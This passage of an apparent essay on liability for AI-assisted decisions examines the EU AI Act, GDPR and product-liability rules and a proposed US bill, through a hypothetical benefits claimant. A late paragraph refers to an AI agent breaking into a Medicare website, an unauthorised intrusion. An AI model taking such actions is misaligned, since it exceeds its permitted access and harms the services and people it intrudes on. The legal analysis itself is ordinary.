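The AI Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people qualify for public benefits. According to the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system. The Act would therefore not have covered Robodebt, though a fixed rule can do as much damage as a learned one. Harker's system counts as an AI system only if it does more than follow rules written by people, for instance by learning from past claims when to recommend refusal.

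The developer of a high-risk system, whom the Act calls the provider, must:

- identify risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them;
- use relevant and representative data to train and test the system;
- document how the system works and how it performed in tests, and keep the documents for ten years in case a regulator wants them;
- make the system record its operation automatically in logs;
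- tell deployers how accurate it is and in what circumstances it may fail;
- design it so that people can oversee it.

Of the Act's rules, the one on human oversight relates most closely to the experiments on automation bias. The developer must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names as a particular danger when a system recommends decisions to people. This last requirement is modest, because a developer might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, and a busy official who is aware of the bias may still give in to it.

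The deployer has to follow the developer's instructions, check that any data it feeds in are suitable, and monitor how the system performs. If the deployer suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the developer. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A public body must also assess in advance how the system could affect people's rights, and must tell people like Petrie that it is using AI in decisions about them.

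The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that "support" includes it, and that Harker's office has not supported her.

None of these duties falls on Harker herself. The office is the deployer under the Act, and her only duties are those set by her employer and national law. This gives some protection against moral crumple zones, because a regulator would start with the office's arrangements rather than her click.

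A person seriously affected by such a decision also has a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of what part the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This makes answerability a legal duty of the office Petrie has dealt with, not of the software company.

Regulators can fine developers and deployers that break these rules, though each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. Petrie can complain to a regulator, but the Act does not entitle him to compensation.

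### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the necessary technical standards were not ready. The resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in other products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit and law enforcement in the first group, which also includes AI for public benefits.

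The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties on developers and deployers. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027. Public authorities may have longer to comply for systems they already own, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030.

Until then, claimants have to rely mainly on data protection law. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing and has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a benefits office. If Harker accepts every recommendation without reading the file, Petrie can argue that the system made the decision,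 even though Harker formally approved it.

### Liability for defective software

Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The European Union's replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly includes software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), it also covers cloud services and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed a similar change in October 2026.

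The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state must pass its own law by that date. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, even if they cause harm later. By June 2026 only Hungary had passed its law, though ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. The delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot sue a private company based on a directive alone.

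A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The epistemic account also uses the word "entitled", but here it refers to what people in general may expect, so the manufacturer can be liable to a pedestrian who had never heard of its product.

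The directive addresses Matthias's worry about machines that change after they leave the factory. A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software that they still control, for example because they can update it. The maker of Matthias's robot pet could not defend itself just by showing that the pet had taught itself to gallop. The maker could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This defence resembles the knowledge condition, but it is harder to meet because the manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant.

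The directive also makes the problem of many hands less serious for victims. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to settle their shares among themselves. A company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as a careless official, contributed to the harm, and it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to her. These rules come close to Kiener's claim that responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it, though they apply to payment and not to answerability.

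Proving a defect in software is difficult when the manufacturer has all the evidence. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, explains that this imbalance has long defeated claims about complex technology. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. Trade secrets may justify restricting who sees the evidence, but they do not automatically justify withholding it, which is what Northpointe did with COMPAS.

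The court must also presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

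The main limit is that compensation covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. The child hurt by Matthias's robot pet could claim, but purely financial loss is not covered, so the executive who missed a meeting because of the lift could not.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have covered claims against careless deployers as well as developers, for any kind of harm that national law compensates, including financial loss and discrimination.

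Suppose a company ignores the instructions for its hiring software, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. Under ordinary national law, she has to prove that the company was careless, that its carelessness affected the output, and that the output kept her from getting the job. An outsider may find the second point almost impossible to prove. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Once she had proved the other two points, the court would have presumed that the carelessness affected the output, if this was reasonably likely.

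In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the governments and Parliament, and it formally did so in the second half of the year. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, links the withdrawal to European worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. Some opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. That argument is weak for the rejected applicant, because the AI Act gives her no compensation and the Product Liability Directive does not cover her kind of loss.

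People like Petrie lost less from the withdrawal than one might expect, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gives advice and a human then decides. The stated reason was that the damage is then no harder to trace than if no AI were involved. That is true of tracing the refusal to Harker, but not of finding out why the system recommended refusal or whether the developer should have prevented it.

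### What Petrie could recover

Suppose Petrie's case arises in an EU country in 2028, and the office has just bought the system, so all the new rules apply. The developer should have tested the system on people who share a name and warned the office about any weakness it found. The office should have given Harker enough support to catch the error, and it owes Petrie an explanation. If the office tells him that the system found undeclared earnings at a company he has never worked for, he can show that it has mistaken him for someone else.

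Suppose also that his appeal takes four months, during which he misses €3,600 in benefits. Losing the flat costs him €2,400 in moving and storage, and he spends €1,500 on treatment for depression.

| Loss | Can he claim it from the developer as product liability? | What else could he try? |
|---|---|---|
| €3,600 in benefits | No, it is financial loss | An appeal, after which the office pays the arrears |
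| €2,400 from losing the flat | No, it is financial loss | A claim against the office under national law or the GDPR |
| €1,500 for treatment | Possibly, if a doctor diagnosed the depression | The same claims against the office |
| Distress without a diagnosis | No | A GDPR claim against the office |

Even the claim for treatment is uncertain. Petrie would have to persuade a court that a false statement about his earnings counts as a safety failure and that it caused his illness. His best argument might be that the system broke the AI Act's rules on data or accuracy, but the developer would reply that those rules are not meant to prevent depression.

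His claim under the GDPR looks stronger. The office used inaccurate personal data, and the regulation provides compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach, unless the office can prove that it was in no way responsible. The unopened letter would make that hard to prove.

A small change in the facts could leave Petrie with much less. Suppose the payroll data were correct and were his, but the system wrongly inferred from an unusual pattern of work that he was still employed. Harker read the whole file and found nothing to contradict that inference, and the office followed every instruction. Petrie wins his appeal with new evidence and receives the €3,600. But if national law requires fault and the court finds no breach of data protection law, he recovers nothing for the flat. If he misses the deadline for the appeal, he may not even get the arrears.

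The developer might owe him nothing even if it had been careless. In Germany, for example, a company usually does not have to pay for purely financial loss that it negligently causes to someone with whom it has no contract. This gives the developer less reason to be careful. Suppose 40 offices use the system, and each wrongly refuses five people a year. Each of those people loses €2,400 even after winning an appeal, so together they lose €480,000 a year. A correction that cost €100,000 and prevented nine-tenths of the errors would save them €432,000 in the first year alone, but the developer would receive none of that money. The offices could insist on the correction when they buy the system, but they do not bear the loss either.

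The law may leave another gap when a government builds its own software. The Product Liability Directive covers products that someone supplies or first uses "in the course of a commercial activity". It probably doesn't cover a program that a ministry writes solely to run its own benefits scheme, even if the program makes someone ill.

### Duties without evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written in November 2026, Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation has the legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain the decision. An AI-assisted decision usually results from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human steps, with different companies controlling different parts. Records often show what went into an AI service and what came out, but not which version of the model ran, what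 instructions and documents it received, or what threshold turned its output into a recommendation. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that an office tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

The AI Act helps with this only in part. The developer of a high-risk system must build in logging, explain how to interpret the logs, and agree in writing with its suppliers on the information they will provide. But for most of these systems the Act does not list what a log must contain. The deployer may delete the logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer, and by then a claimant may have only just found a lawyer. The developer must keep its technical documents for ten years, but it has to provide them on request only to regulators, not to claimants.

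The objection is strongest against a demand to reconstruct exactly how the system reached its output, which the right to an explanation does not clearly require. Petrie needs to know the grounds on which the office refused him, and an office that cannot reconstruct the recommendation can still read his file and decide the claim again. It can then give reasons if the file supports the refusal, and should pay him if it doesn't. An office that can neither reconstruct the recommendation nor decide the claim again from his file had no adequate grounds for refusing him, however good its logs are.

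Deciding one claim again does not show whether the same fault affected other claimants, or who should pay for the damage. To establish that, investigators need to know which version of the system ran and what data it used. The disclosure rule is weak here because it covers only evidence that the defendant has. A developer that never recorded the version could reply that it has nothing to hand over. The directive's preamble partly addresses this problem by saying that a court should presume a product defective if it cannot log its operation as the law requires. But a system whose logs meet the legal requirements could still lack the particular record Petrie needs.

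An office can avoid much of this difficulty through its purchase contract, which can require the supplier to record the version, settings and data behind every recommendation, keep the records for as long as claimants can appeal, and hand them over on request. An office that buys a system without these terms and later says it cannot explain a refusal comes close to culpable ignorance. A small council may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large technology company, which is a good reason for lawmakers to make them compulsory.

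### The American draft

In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed a different basis for liability in the SAFE AI Act, publishing an outline in November 2026 and a draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies that broke its rules would face civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill is not law, and most of its measures would begin 18 months after it passed.

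The draft's liability rule describes the model as acting, as the agency account does, but makes the developer liable, as the tool account does. The developer pays for harm the model causes, even if nobody wanted it to act that way, much as an employer pays for harm an employee causes under vicarious liability.

Services Australia could not claim under the Product Liability Directive for the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare website. Only individuals can claim under the directive, not public bodies, and the agent injured nobody and destroyed no data. Under a rule like the American one, however, the agency would be a third party against which a model had taken an unintended action, and it could seek the cost of investigating and repairing the breach if the law covered such losses. Australia's own proposed offence would instead punish OpenAI, and only if it had failed to take reasonable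 steps.

Petrie might do no better under the American draft than under the European directive. The draft concerns frontier models, the most advanced ones, and a program that checks benefit claims is unlikely to contain one. Even if it did, the developer could argue that a recommendation on a screen is not an action against anyone, and that Harker, not the program, refused the claim. The draft was written for agents that break into websites, and it does not easily fit a system that gives bad advice. It also needs to define "unintended". If an official sets a system to refuse as many claims as possible, the deployer intended the refusals, even if the developer would be appalled.

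The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has proposed a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies reimburse the developer. The institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents does have a reason to prevent them. But deployers cause some accidents by using a model carelessly, and a developer that could not recover the cost from them would have to raise its prices for everyone, monitor its customers or turn some of them away. In Petrie's case, much of the carelessness was the office's, because it set the quota that kept Harker from opening the letter. A rule that made only the developer pay would give the office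 no reason to change the quota.
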